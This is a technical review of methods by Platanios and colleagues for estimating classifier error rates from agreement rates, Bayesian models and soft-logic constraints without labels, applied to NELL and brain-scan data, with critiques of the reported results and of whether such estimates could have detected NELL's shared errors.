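| Error rate of each | Joint error rate of each pair | Product of the two error rates | Sum of squared differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0003 |
| 11.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
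| 30.0% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 0.0363 |

The method selects an error rate of 11.3%. If the classifiers share most of their errors and the true rate is 30%, this estimate is far too low. The method favors independent errors but allows for dependence when the agreement rates require it. Often they don't require it, even when the errors are dependent.

With three classifiers, the exact formula and the least-dependence method almost never give different answers. Whenever the exact formula gives error rates between 0 and 0.5, those rates reproduce all the agreement data without any dependence, so the least-dependence method returns the same rates. In the earlier example, three observers are each wrong 20% of the time and the first two always give the same answer, yet both methods estimate error rates of 0%, 0% and 32%. With four classifiers, there are seven non-redundant agreement rates but only four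 individual error rates, so a model that assumes independence usually can't fit the data exactly, and the mismatch gives some information about shared errors.

The paper mentions other possible objectives, such as minimizing the sum of the squared error rates, which would give the most optimistic solution that fits the agreement data. The choice of objective is an assumption about the classifiers, and the unlabeled data can't show which choice is right.

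### Computing the solution

The number of unknowns roughly doubles with each added classifier. To save time, Platanios and colleagues also tried a version that solves only for individual and pairwise error rates. It approximates the larger joint rates from smaller ones. For three classifiers, this means

e₁₂₃ ≈ ⅓ (e₁₂e₃ + e₁₃e₂ + e₂₃e₁).

This version ran three times faster with four classifiers and eight times faster with eight, with little change in accuracy. Larger groups of classifiers rarely all agree, so their agreement rates are noisy, and leaving those rates out may do little harm.

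The least-dependence problem is not convex in general, because its objective contains products of unknowns. The paper describes it as convex, which would mean that a solver could not stop at a false minimum. For example, if two classifiers agree 80% of the time, their dependence is zero when their error rates are 0 and 0.2, and also when the rates are swapped. A convex objective would then have to be zero at the midpoint, where both error rates are 0.1, but the dependence there is not zero.

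The choice of solver mattered. In an undated later report, Platanios and colleagues repeated the experiments with a different solver and with 11 classifiers for the brain data described below, which means 2,047 unknowns. The full method's estimates were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the pairwise version. They concluded that the solver had probably failed on the larger problem. In their 2016 paper, which introduced a way to pool evidence across categories, they left out the full method's results for the same data because the solver failed.

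### Two versions based on likelihood

Platanios and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood. If all the classifiers agree on a phrase, either all are right or all are wrong. If they split into two groups, either the first group is wrong and the second right, or the reverse. For each phrase, the program adds the probabilities of the two cases, then multiplies these sums over all phrases to get the likelihood.

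This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, but their model assumes conditional independence and uses the label each observer gave. The 2014 version makes no independence assumption and records only which classifiers agreed. For four classifiers, it therefore leaves the same eight quantities undetermined as the agreement equations do. Infinitely many sets of error rates can give the observed splits the same likelihood, so the program's result depends on its starting point and search method.

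A third method adds the least-dependence objective to the likelihood as a penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty favors some of the equally likely solutions over others. The results depended strongly on λ, which Platanios and colleagues set to 10 to make the penalty about as large as the likelihood term.

### The two data sets

The NELL data covered 15 categories, including animals, cities, diseases, proteins and rivers. Each category had between 18,826 and 21,840 labeled phrases, for a total of about 308,000. For every category, four logistic regression classifiers judged whether a phrase belonged to it. Logistic regression adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability. One classifier used the adjectives that occur with the phrase on millions of web pages, another used the verbs, and a third used the words and phrases that appear with it. The fourth used the phrase's spelling.

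Platanios and colleagues removed the labels, computed the agreement rates and used them to estimate the error rates. They then used the removed labels to count each classifier's actual mistakes. The paper doesn't explain where the labels came from. If some came from NELL's own knowledge base, mistakes there could have made the classifiers and the labels wrong in the same way.

The second data set came from brain scans of eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. Each classifier used 40 seconds of brain activity to predict which of two story passages the person had been reading. The eight classifiers represented the text in different ways, for instance by word length, parts of speech or the characters' emotions. The task was repeated for 11 locations in the brain, with 924 labeled examples for each.

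The table gives the mean absolute deviation for the individual error rates, in percentage points.

| Method | NELL, all phrases | NELL, 50 phrases per category | Brain, 4 classifiers | Brain, 8 classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact formula, three classifiers | 2.82 | – | – | – |
| Least dependence | 0.49 | 0.82 | 10.97 | 4.36 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.77 | 20.06 | 10.60 | 32.02 |
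| Likelihood with penalty | 1.54 | 13.11 | 9.61 | 27.95 |

The 2014 paper describes this measure at one point as a sum over classifiers, but it interprets the results as averages. A 2017 rerun supports reading them as averages. Platanios and colleagues tested the least-dependence method on the NELL data again and reported a sum of 2.60 points over the four classifiers, or 0.65 each, which is close to the 0.66 that the undated report gives for the same method.

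### How good were the NELL estimates?

Whether an average error of half a percentage point is small depends on the error rates being estimated. The 2014 paper charts the true error rates for five categories, on scales that end at 10% for beverages, birds and proteins, 20% for body parts and 30% for people. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, an estimate that is off by 0.49 points is off by about a tenth of the true value, which would be accurate enough to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one. An error of 2.82 points, as with the exact formula, would be more than half of the true value. Some of the formula's estimates were also outside the possible range.

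Platanios and colleagues emphasize that the least-dependence method was almost six times as accurate as the exact formula. But it used four classifiers and the formula used three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the independence assumption. The formula's three classifiers used adjectives, verbs, and surrounding words and phrases, which probably overlap a good deal. The fourth used spelling, a very different kind of evidence. With only the first three, the least-dependence method would have returned the same estimates as the formula wherever those were possible error rates, so much of the improvement must depend on the fourth classifier.

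The 0.82-point error reported for 50 phrases per category may describe how closely the method estimated the classifiers' error rates on those 50 phrases, not on new ones. The paper computed agreement rates and true error rates from the same phrases elsewhere, and it may have done so here. An estimate without labels is unlikely to come within 0.82 points of the long-run rate, since even someone who counted a classifier's mistakes on 50 randomly chosen labeled phrases would typically misjudge a 5% error rate by about 2.5 points.

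A much simpler method is to judge each classifier against the majority vote. In the 2017 rerun, Platanios and colleagues found that this came closer to the true error rates than the least-dependence method did. On the NELL data, its deviations added up to 0.47 points over the four classifiers, compared with 2.60 for least dependence. It was also more accurate on the brain data and on two newer NELL data sets, on which the 2017 paper introduced a method that uses logical constraints between categories.

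The majority vote did surprisingly well, given that it counts a classifier as correct when it joins a mistaken majority. According to Platanios and colleagues' undated report, the majority's answer was wrong for 5.6% of the NELL phrases. Both findings can be true if most of the wrong answers came from two-against-two ties. When the method breaks a tie wrongly, it counts two wrong classifiers as correct and two correct ones as wrong, and over many phrases these mistakes can cancel out. In any case, the least-dependence method's low deviation in 2014 is not strong evidence that its more complicated calculation was necessary.

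The task may have been easy. The follow-up paper used the same data, and in 2016 a reviewer for the machine-learning conference ICML suggested that if the classifiers had learned from labeled examples, they might work well and agree so often that estimating their accuracy would be very easy. Another reviewer asked to see the true error rates, which would have given readers a sense of scale.

The 2014 paper reports that the least-dependence method ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The 2017 rerun found small ranking errors, equivalent to swapping two neighboring classifiers in about a quarter of the categories. A system could still use such a ranking to decide which classifiers to trust more, but it couldn't tell from the ranking alone if all four had become worse.

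The test also evaluated the classifiers at only one point in time, without retraining them on each other's outputs. The results show that agreement rates can give good estimates for a particular set of classifiers, but not that the estimates would follow a change in accuracy. This is a serious gap for a self-training system, because when classifiers learn the same mistakes from a shared knowledge base, their agreement can rise, which would tend to lower the least-dependence method's error estimates.

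### The brain scans

Error rates were harder to estimate on the brain data. With four randomly chosen classifiers, the least-dependence estimates were off by 11 points on average. Always guessing 25% would be off by 12.5 points on average if the true error rates were spread evenly between 0% and 50%. The two likelihood methods did slightly better, but not by enough to make their estimates useful.

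With all eight classifiers, the average error of the least-dependence method fell to 4.4 points. Platanios and colleagues conclude that more classifiers give better estimates. This is plausible, since each additional classifier provides more agreement rates, but the experiment compares only one random set of four with the full set of eight. In the undated report, the majority vote of 11 classifiers was wrong on 19.8% of the examples, which gives an idea of how hard the task was. An average error of 4.4 points is acceptable for classifiers that are wrong 20% or 30% of the time, but it would be useless for most of the NELL categories.

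The likelihood methods became much worse with eight classifiers, and their average errors were 28 and 32 points. If all the true error rates are below 50%, guessing 25% every time would have done better, because that guess can never be off by more than 25 points. Platanios and colleagues suggest that there were too many unknowns for the optimizer to solve for reliably. But without a penalty, even a perfect optimizer would have had no basis for choosing among the equally likely solutions.

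### A dependence of 8.18

NELL's developers had tried hard to make its classifiers err independently. To show that they had not succeeded, Platanios and colleagues used the labels to compute

(1/Z) Σ |eᵢⱼ / (eᵢeⱼ) − 1|,

where the sum covers all pairs of classifiers and Z is the number of pairs. They then averaged the result over the 15 categories. The value is 0 if all pairs make independent errors. For NELL it was 8.18, so joint errors were on average about nine times as frequent as independence predicts. For two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time, independence gives a joint error rate of 0.25%. Nine times that is about 2.3%, or nearly half of each classifier's mistakes.

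The measure is very sensitive to the error rates. For two identical classifiers, which make all the same mistakes, it is 4 if they are wrong 20% of the time and 99 if they are wrong 1% of the time. A few categories with very low error rates could therefore account for much of the average.

Rare categories can also produce a high value even under conditional independence, so a high value doesn't have to mean that the classifiers rely on the same misleading evidence. The following illustration, which is not in the paper, extends the earlier example of two classifiers that each miss half the cities and wrongly accept 1% of other phrases. Only the category's share of phrases changes from row to row.

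| Share of phrases in the category | Error rate of each | Joint error rate | Joint rate ÷ product | Dependence measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 3.45% | 1.26% | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| 2% | 1.98% | 0.51% | 13.0 | 12.0 |

When the category makes up 10% of phrases, as in the earlier example, the dependence measure is 6.2, about three-quarters of NELL's 8.18. In the two rows with rarer categories, it is higher than NELL's.

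The exact formula would underestimate the error rates here. With a 10% category, each pair of three such classifiers would agree on 93.2% of phrases, and the formula would put each classifier's error rate at 3.5% instead of 5.9%. This difference of 2.4 points is close to the average error of 2.82 points that Platanios and colleagues found on the NELL data. The least-dependence method would also give 3.5%, because that error rate requires no dependence among the three classifiers.

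Dawid and Skene's method assumes conditional independence, so it should have worked well on the NELL data if rarity explained all the dependence there. In the 2017 rerun by Platanios and colleagues, its deviations added up to 7.08 points over the four classifiers, compared with 2.60 for the least-dependence method. This suggests that the classifiers also shared errors within each label. But the labels that Dawid and Skene's method inferred were so poor that EM may have settled on a bad solution, in which case the result is weak evidence about the classifiers. Working out how much of the 8.18 came from rare categories would require each classifier's miss rate and false-positive rate, and the 2014 paper reports only overall error rates.

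## Pooling evidence across categories and using logical constraints

The least-dependence method handled one category at a time, needed an output from every classifier on every phrase, and did not infer the phrases' true labels. In 2016, Platanios and colleagues introduced a statistical model that infers the true labels and the error rates together and can pool evidence from several categories. A year later they added facts about the categories, such as that no city is a fish and that every city is a location. Such facts can reveal an error even when all the classifiers agree.

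### Inferring labels and error rates together

The 2016 model is Bayesian, meaning that it begins with a probability distribution over the unknowns and updates it with the data. It describes how the outputs for one category could have arisen:

1. Draw p, the share of phrases that belong to the category, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Give each phrase a true label, which is "yes" with probability p.
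3. Draw an error rate eⱼ for each classifier j from a Beta(1, 10) distribution. Its mean is 9%, and it gives error rates above 50% a probability of less than one in a thousand.
4. For each phrase and each classifier, copy the true label with probability 1 − eⱼ and reverse it otherwise.

The program is given only the results of step 4 and infers the rest from them. Step 3 makes the mirror-image solution, in which the classifiers are mostly wrong, extremely unlikely from the start.

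The program works backward using Gibbs sampling, which redraws each unknown in turn while holding the others at their current values. Suppose the current values are p = 0.2 and error rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and that the first two classifiers accept a phrase while the third rejects it. The weight for "yes" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0486, and the weight for "no" is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.0056, so the program draws "yes" with probability 0.0486 / 0.0542, or about 0.90. EM would have counted the phrase as nine-tenths of a "yes", whereas Gibbs sampling picks one label at random and may pick the other in a later round.

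After drawing all the labels, the program counts each classifier's mistakes against them and draws a new error rate for each classifier. If a classifier differs from the drawn labels on 900 of 10,000 phrases, its new error rate is drawn from a Beta(901, 9,110) distribution, which is tightly concentrated around 9%. Platanios and colleagues discarded the first 4,000 rounds, kept every tenth of the next 2,000, and averaged the 200 that remained.

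The share of those rounds in which a phrase was labeled "yes" serves as a combined label, expressed as a probability. If a classifier gives no output for a phrase, as may happen when NELL's spelling classifier lacks evidence, its factor is left out of the product. This assumes that a missing output carries no information about the label, which is questionable if a classifier tends to give no output for phrases outside the category.

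### Independence comes back

The 2014 method was designed to avoid assuming independent errors, but the simple 2016 model assumes them again. Step 4 reverses labels separately for each classifier, so one classifier's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. It also gives each classifier the same error rate on members and non-members, so both kinds of independence hold. An ICML reviewer of the paper by Platanios and colleagues asked how the model could avoid the problems with independence found in the 2014 work. Another wanted an artificial example in which the model fails.

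The classifiers described earlier provide such an example. Each misses half the cities and wrongly accepts 1% of other phrases, and 10% of phrases are cities. Three such classifiers can satisfy conditional independence, but they make errors far more often on cities than on other phrases. With unlimited data, the simple model would estimate an error rate of about 4.2% for each, when the true rate is 5.9%, and would estimate that fewer than 3% of phrases are cities. When two classifiers accept a phrase and the third rejects it, the phrase is nearly always a city, but the model assigns a higher probability to both acceptances being mistakes.

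Platanios and colleagues recognized that agreement can be misleading. They describe asking ten people a political question and getting the same answer from eight, all of whom belong to one party. The eight votes are then weaker evidence than they seem. But their simple model cannot represent party membership, so if each person has an error rate of 20% and both answers are equally likely beforehand, it gives odds of 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, that the eight are right.

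### Grouping categories and classifiers

The paper's second model pools evidence by sorting categories into groups in which each classifier has a single error rate. If each classifier, including the spelling one, is about as accurate on rivers as on lakes, phrases from both categories can contribute to the same estimates. The model uses a Dirichlet process, so the number of groups is not fixed in advance. A category either starts a new group or joins an existing one, and it is more likely to join a group that is larger or whose error rates better explain the classifiers' outputs for that category.

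A third model also groups the classifiers, so that several of them can share an error rate. Platanios and colleagues present this as a way to account for dependence between classifiers, but the model groups them by how often they are wrong, not by whether they are wrong on the same phrases. Two classifiers with error rates of 10% fit in the same group whether they make all the same mistakes or have none in common, so the model would still count classifiers that make the same mistakes as independent sources of evidence.

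The experiments reused the NELL and brain data from 2014, with 11 classifiers for the brain scans. The baselines included the majority vote, the agreement-rate method and several methods for combining answers from paid online workers. Dawid and Skene's method did so badly that Platanios and colleagues left it off their charts. With all the data, the three new models beat the baselines and performed about equally well. With a tenth of the data, the model that groups both categories and classifiers did best, followed by the one that groups only categories.

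The charts use a logarithmic scale, which makes small differences look large, and two of the ICML reviewers thought grouping added little to the simple model. A year later, Platanios and colleagues published even less favorable results for the same NELL data. The simple model's estimates were off by an average of 0.15 percentage points per classifier with all the data and 0.16 with a tenth of it. Grouping both categories and classifiers gave errors of 0.63 and 0.61 points. Grouping only the categories worked as well as the simple model with all the data, but its average error was 11 points with a tenth of the data.

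Even a tenth of the NELL data is about 2,000 phrases per category, which leaves little for pooling to improve. Categories with a few dozen phrases would have been a better test. Pooling also risks hiding failures, because when the classifiers start to go wrong in one category, low error rates in the rest of its group may make the estimate for that category too low.

### Rules with degrees of truth

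The 2017 method uses two kinds of constraint. Mutual exclusion means that a phrase can belong to at most one of two categories, such as bird and fish. Subsumption means that every member of one category also belongs to another, as every bird is an animal. *Creating Training Sets via Weak Indirect Supervision* (2021) uses such relations to train classifiers for labels that none of its sources can give directly. It also lists overlapping categories, which offer no check because any combination of answers is possible.

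Platanios and colleagues express the constraints in probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. "A and B" has the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and "not A" has the value 1 − A. The rule "if A and B, then C" is broken by the amount

max(0, A + B − 1 − C).

For example, if A and B are both fully true and C is 0.7 true, the rule is broken by 0.3. The program searches for the labels and error rates that minimize the total penalty for broken rules, where some rules count more than others.

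For one classifier, let f_A be the probability it gives that a phrase belongs to category A, Y_A the unknown true label, and e_A the classifier's unknown error rate for A. The symbol ¬ means "not". The rules are:

| Purpose | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| A classifier that isn't wrong matches the truth | f_A and ¬e_A → Y_A; ¬f_A and ¬e_A → ¬Y_A |
| A classifier that is wrong contradicts it | f_A and e_A → ¬Y_A; ¬f_A and e_A → Y_A |
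| Classifiers are usually right (can have a lower weight) | f_A → Y_A; ¬f_A → ¬Y_A |
| A and B are mutually exclusive | f_A and Y_B → e_A |
| A includes all of B | ¬f_A and Y_B → e_A |

The rules in the first two rows serve the same purpose as the earlier agreement-based methods. Suppose the true labels are known and every output is 0 or 1. A phrase that the classifier gets right breaks one of these rules by e, and a phrase that it gets wrong breaks one by 1 − e. If the penalties are squared and equally weighted, a classifier that is right on r phrases and wrong on w has a total penalty of re² + w(1 − e)², which is smallest when e equals its error rate, w/(r + w). Without squaring, the penalty would be smallest at e = 0 for any classifier that is right more often than wrong. Soft logic permits both squared and unsquared penalties, and a reviewer asked which the experiments used.

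This calculation also helps explain why the method gives useful results without constraints, which one reviewer questioned in the published reviews of the 2017 paper by Platanios and colleagues. The program in effect takes a weighted vote on each phrase and measures every classifier against it, adjusting the weights and the votes together. Its estimates will be good when the vote is good, but it will treat a mistake shared by most of the classifiers as correct.

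### One phrase through the rules

In an illustration in the 2017 paper, two classifiers judge the word "sparrow". The last two columns give the program's estimates of each classifier's error rate for the category.

| Category | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Combined label | Error rate, classifier 1 | Error rate, classifier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1% | 1% |
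| Fish | 10% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Bird | 26% | 84% | 75% | 57% | 9% |

The classifiers disagree about whether a sparrow is a bird. Classifier 2 gives "bird" a probability of 0.84 and has an error rate of 9%, so the first rule requires "bird" to be at least 0.84 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.75 true. The combined label is 0.75, which just satisfies the rule. Classifier 1 gives "not a bird" a probability of 0.74 and has an error rate of 57%, so the corresponding rule requires "not a bird" to be at least 0.74 + 0.43 − 1 = 0.17 true. The combined label makes it 0.25 true, which satisfies this rule too. If classifier 1's error rate were 10%, the rule would require 0.64 and be broken by 0.39. The program can therefore reduce the penalty by assigning classifier 1 a high error rate for birds.

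The constraints have no effect here. Birds and fish are mutually exclusive, so the exclusion rule adds classifier 1's output for "fish", 0.10, to the value of the "bird" label, 0.75. The sum is less than 1, so the rule imposes no requirement. The subsumption rule has no effect either, because it adds 0.05 for "not an animal" to the same 0.75, which is also less than 1.

If classifier 1 had instead given "fish" a probability of 0.90, the exclusion rule would require an error rate of at least 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65. The estimated rate of 5% is 0.60 too low. To reduce this gap, the program could raise classifier 1's error rate for fish or lower the probability that a sparrow is a bird. It would mostly lower the probability, because a single phrase has little influence on an error rate that applies to thousands of phrases. If the classifier called hundreds of birds fish, the program would raise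 its estimated error rate.

The exclusion rule can also raise the estimated error rate too far. Suppose a fish classifier judges 1,000 phrases and gets 50 wrong, all of them birds that it calls fish. Even if the true labels were known, each mistake would break both an agreement rule and an exclusion rule. With equal weights and squared penalties, the estimate would be 100/1,050, or 9.5%, instead of 5%. The weights therefore matter a good deal, and a reviewer asked how they were chosen.

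### Making it fast enough for NELL

Each rule must have a separate copy for every phrase, classifier and relevant pair of categories. For 11 categories, 6 classifiers and 553,940 phrases, trying every combination would produce about 400 million copies of the exclusion rule alone. Platanios and colleagues generate only the copies that could be broken, skipping those for which a classifier gave no output.

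The remaining problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum, as it could in the least-dependence problem. The program splits the problem into many small ones, one per rule, and reconciles their answers. It works most often on the small problems whose answers differ most from the current consensus. The longest run took about 10 minutes on a 2013 laptop, compared with about 100 minutes for the 2016 model that groups both categories and classifiers. The main alternative, Markov logic, uses labels that are strictly true or false and is generally much harder to compute. One reviewer thought a differently designed Markov logic model might have been about as fast.

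### With and without constraints

The experiments tested the constraints on two new data sets, each with 553,940 phrases and six of NELL's classifiers. NELL-7 has seven mutually exclusive categories: bird, fish, mammal, city, country, lake and river. NELL-11 has 11 categories in a hierarchy, with birds under vertebrates and vertebrates under animals, for example. The experiments also used the 2014 NELL data and the brain scans, without constraints.

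The table shows the average error of the estimates per classifier, in percentage points. Platanios and colleagues define their measure as a sum over classifiers, so the values here are their published figures divided by six for the new data sets and by four for the old one.

| Method | NELL-7 | NELL-11 | 2014 NELL data, no constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0.12 |
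| Least dependence (2014) | 4.3 | 5.8 | 0.65 |
| Simple Bayesian model (2016) | 3.9 | 4.9 | 0.15 |
| Grouping categories and classifiers (2016) | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.63 |
| Soft logic (2017) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.09 |

Soft logic was the most accurate method on all three. Platanios and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to the constraints, which is plausible, but they did not run it on NELL-7 or NELL-11 without them. The comparison with the simple Bayesian model gives reason for doubt, because soft logic's error was lower by about as much on the older data, which had no constraints (38%), as on NELL-7 (34%) and NELL-11 (38%). Compared with the majority vote, however, soft logic's advantage was larger with constraints (36% and 41%) than without them (21%).

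Much of the improvement could instead come from soft logic's use of the classifiers' probabilities. The earlier methods round these to yes or no, which loses the difference between a confident answer and a guess. One reviewer suggested this explanation and still considered the question open after reading the authors' reply.

The brain results are harder to interpret. Soft logic's error was a third lower than the majority vote's, but only 5% lower than the simple Bayesian model's. If soft logic's published deviation is a sum over 11 classifiers, its average error would be about 0.35 points. That seems too low, because the pairwise agreement method would then be off by only 0.8 points, and the undated report found it to be off by 5.1. If the brain figures are averages, soft logic was off by 3.8 points.

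The combined labels were much worse on the new data. Platanios and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the program ranks every true member of a category above every other phrase. Soft logic scored 0.51 on NELL-7 and 0.62 on NELL-11, compared with 0.37 and 0.45 for the majority vote. On the 2014 data, the majority vote scored 0.999 and soft logic 0.965. A reviewer asked which data set was more like the problem NELL faced. NELL-7 and NELL-11 are probably the better guide because they come from the system's own six classifiers, including their missing outputs. On those two data sets, an average error of 2.5 to 3 points could hide a serious decline in a classifier that is normally wrong 5% of the time.

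Another reviewer complained that the experiments covered only "carefully engineered settings" and suggested adding tests on artificial data, which could have shown when the method fails. Varying the share of errors that classifiers have in common would have been especially informative.

### What a violated constraint proves

If one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it a fish, at least one of them is wrong. This holds without assuming independence, accuracy above chance, or anything about how frequent either category is. As with disagreement, the rate of these conflicts sets a lower limit on the classifiers' combined error. If a city classifier and a fish classifier both accept the same 3% of phrases, their error rates add up to at least 3%, so at least one of them has an error rate of 1.5% or more.

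Constraints can reveal some errors that agreement cannot. Suppose all the city classifiers accept a phrase that names a fish because they learned the same misleading pattern. Every agreement-based method treats their perfect agreement as evidence of accuracy. But if the fish classifiers also accept the phrase, the two groups contradict each other, because the categories are mutually exclusive. Constraints can also rule out the solution in which every label is reversed. With seven mutually exclusive categories, a phrase has at most one correct "yes", and reversing all the labels would give it at least six.

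Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, shows how much less can be inferred without category constraints. The paper uses only arithmetic that holds for every test, which cannot rule out any level of accuracy when two experts agree completely. Category constraints help by adding facts about the world, but those facts can be wrong. For example, NELL-7 treats "bird" and "country" as mutually exclusive, but "turkey" is both, so two correct classifiers would appear to contradict each other.

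Even a genuine violation doesn't show which classifier is wrong. The phrase may be a city, a fish or neither, in which case both classifiers are wrong. Soft logic resolves this using the other classifiers' votes and estimated error rates, so shared errors can again distort the result. If five bird classifiers wrongly accept a fish and only one fish classifier correctly accepts it, the program may well label the fish classifier wrong.

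Many errors violate no constraint. If every classifier accepts a person's name as a city, there is no contradiction in NELL-7 because it has no category for people. If the classifiers mistake a lake for a river and also reject it as a lake, the answers are consistent. Exclusion cannot detect missed members, because a violation requires two "yes" answers. Subsumption can detect them only in the broader category, for example when a classifier accepts a phrase as a bird but rejects it as an animal. Classifiers that reject every phrase in every category satisfy all the constraints.

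A self-training system can also remove the contradictions that would expose its errors. NELL's promotion rule enforced mutual exclusion, so once NELL accepted a fish as a city, it could not also accept it as a fish. The classifiers then retrained on beliefs that lacked the contradiction.

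## Whether the estimates could have caught NELL's own errors

Platanios and colleagues intended their methods to help NELL monitor itself, but tested them on stored classifier outputs, outside the running program. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), a final report to the US Air Force, lists the estimation algorithms among the project's most successful results and describes the team as "now planning to incorporate this method into NELL". In 2018, NELL's developers wrote that its architecture still had no component for evaluating its own accuracy and that NELL was very weak at monitoring its own progress. For example, it had found no useful new countries for a year but kept looking for them.

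*NELL2RDF* (Giménez-García, Duarte and colleagues, 2018) describes the 14 components that had contributed to NELL's beliefs by about iteration 1075. None of them estimates accuracy from unlabeled data. The component that promotes beliefs is also called ErrorBasedIntegrator, but the paper describes it only as weighing the other components' contributions.

There was little time to add an estimator later. A Hugging Face dataset contains NELL's beliefs from iteration 1115, only 40 iterations further on. Users of the project's Google Groups forum, *NELL*, were asking in February and March 2019 why the server was down. There seems to be no published account of the estimator running inside NELL, so we have to infer whether it would have caught NELL's errors from the errors themselves and the agreement equations.

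### NELL's accuracy, measured by hand

NELL's first run lasted 67 days and 66 iterations. Carlson and colleagues divided it into three periods and checked 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each. Precision, the share of beliefs that were true, fell from 90% in the first period to 71% in the second and 57% in the third. With samples of 100, each figure could be off by 6 to 10 points, so the decline is too large to be due to chance. Precision fell partly because NELL found the easiest facts first and partly because its mistakes led to more mistakes.

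The decline varied widely between categories. All the sampled record labels were correct in every period, but the precision of card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero. Web spam about casinos had led NELL to promote phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". In the last period it promoted 2,472 card games, more than four times as many as in either earlier period.

The developers later ran a much larger evaluation of 18 categories and 13 relations. They chose 12 points in NELL's history, from iteration 166 to iteration 1026 in November 2016, and recreated the system at each point by retraining it on the knowledge base from that iteration. Each version ranked its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of the 31 predicates. People then judged 50 predictions from each list: the top 10, 20 from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 from further down. Many predictions appeared in more than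 one list, so this took about 11,000 judgments.

The evaluation used mean average precision, which is higher when correct beliefs are nearer the top of a ranked list. For each correct belief in a list, one calculates the share of beliefs from the top down to that point that are correct. The average of these shares is the list's average precision. If the first and third of three beliefs are correct, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the mean over the 31 predicates rose from 0.30 to 0.55.

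So NELL's reading improved on average over these years, but not through self-training alone. The developers kept adding new components, and people sent in 85,088 corrections during the first 802 iterations, nearly all marking beliefs as false. The evaluation left out phrases that had received this feedback, but NELL had still learned from the feedback.

Precision also varied widely between predicates, which the average doesn't show. It was well above 95% for rivers and body parts and well below 50% for machine-learning authors and for which cities are capitals of which countries. In the category of sports team positions, NELL had correct members such as "quarterback" and "first base", but it had also learned to classify phrases ending in "layer" as sports positions with high confidence, so it accepted "defence layer" and "cloud layer". According to the developers, NELL had no easy way to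 detect that most such phrases don't belong.

Hand evaluation can find a problem like this only in the predicates that people check, which here were 31 of 754. A label-free monitor would have been valuable if it could have identified the bad ones among the other 723.

### A small error rate can mean many false beliefs

The "layer" error might have been too small for a monitor to detect, even if only one classifier made it. The estimates from Platanios and colleagues are error rates over all phrases, and almost all phrases lie outside any given category. Suppose a sample of 20,000 phrases contains 200 sports positions and 50 phrases that end in "layer" but are not sports positions. A spelling classifier that accepts all 250 and nothing else has an error rate of 0.25%, although a fifth of the phrases it accepts are wrong. The least-dependence method's estimates for NELL were off by 0.49 percentage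 points on average, about twice that error rate.

A monitor could look only at phrases that at least one classifier accepts, which would make the 50 false positives a much larger share of the sample. But selecting phrases by the classifiers' outputs makes their errors dependent on one another, because if two classifiers reject a phrase in such a sample, the third must have accepted it.

### When one classifier drifts and when all of them do

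Larger errors are easier to detect, provided the classifiers don't share them. In an invented example, three classifiers begin with independent errors and an error rate of 10% each, so each pair agrees on 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 2 × 0.01 = 82% of inputs. The table shows how each of three changes affects the agreement rates and the estimates from the three-classifier formula.

| Change | True error rates | Agreement (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Estimated error rates |
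| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10%, 10%, 10% | 82%, 82%, 82% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Classifier 3 gets worse on its own | 10%, 10%, 30% | 82%, 66%, 66% | 10%, 10%, 30% |
| Classifiers 1 and 2 learn the same mistakes | 19%, 19%, 10% | 83.8%, 74.8%, 74.8% | 8.9%, 8.9%, 19.8% |
| All three learn the same mistakes | 19%, 19%, 19% | 83.8%, 83.8%, 83.8% | 8.9%, 8.9%, 8.9% |

If classifier 3 gets worse on its own, the formula gives the correct error rate for all three classifiers, and a developer would know which one to repair. Classifier 3's agreement with each of the others falls to 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 2 × 0.03 = 66%, while the other two agree with each other as often as before.

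In the last two rows, retraining causes the affected classifiers to make the same mistake on a randomly chosen 10% of inputs. On the other 90%, each still errs independently 10% of the time. An affected classifier's true error rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Any two affected classifiers always agree on the shared mistakes and agree on 82% of the other inputs, so their overall agreement rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 83.8%.

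When all three classifiers have learned the mistake, the estimated error rate falls from 10% to 8.9%, although the true rate has nearly doubled. Three classifiers with independent errors and a true error rate of 8.9% would produce exactly the same agreement rates. If the shared mistakes spread to 30% of inputs, the true error rate rises to 37% while the estimate falls to 6.8%.

The third row is arguably worse for a developer who acts on the estimates. Two agreement rates have dropped, so monitoring would detect a change, but the formula attributes it to classifier 3, the only one that hasn't changed. Retraining classifier 3 to match the others would remove the disagreement and leave all three with the same mistake.

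With only three classifiers, the least-dependence method gives the same answers as the formula in every row.

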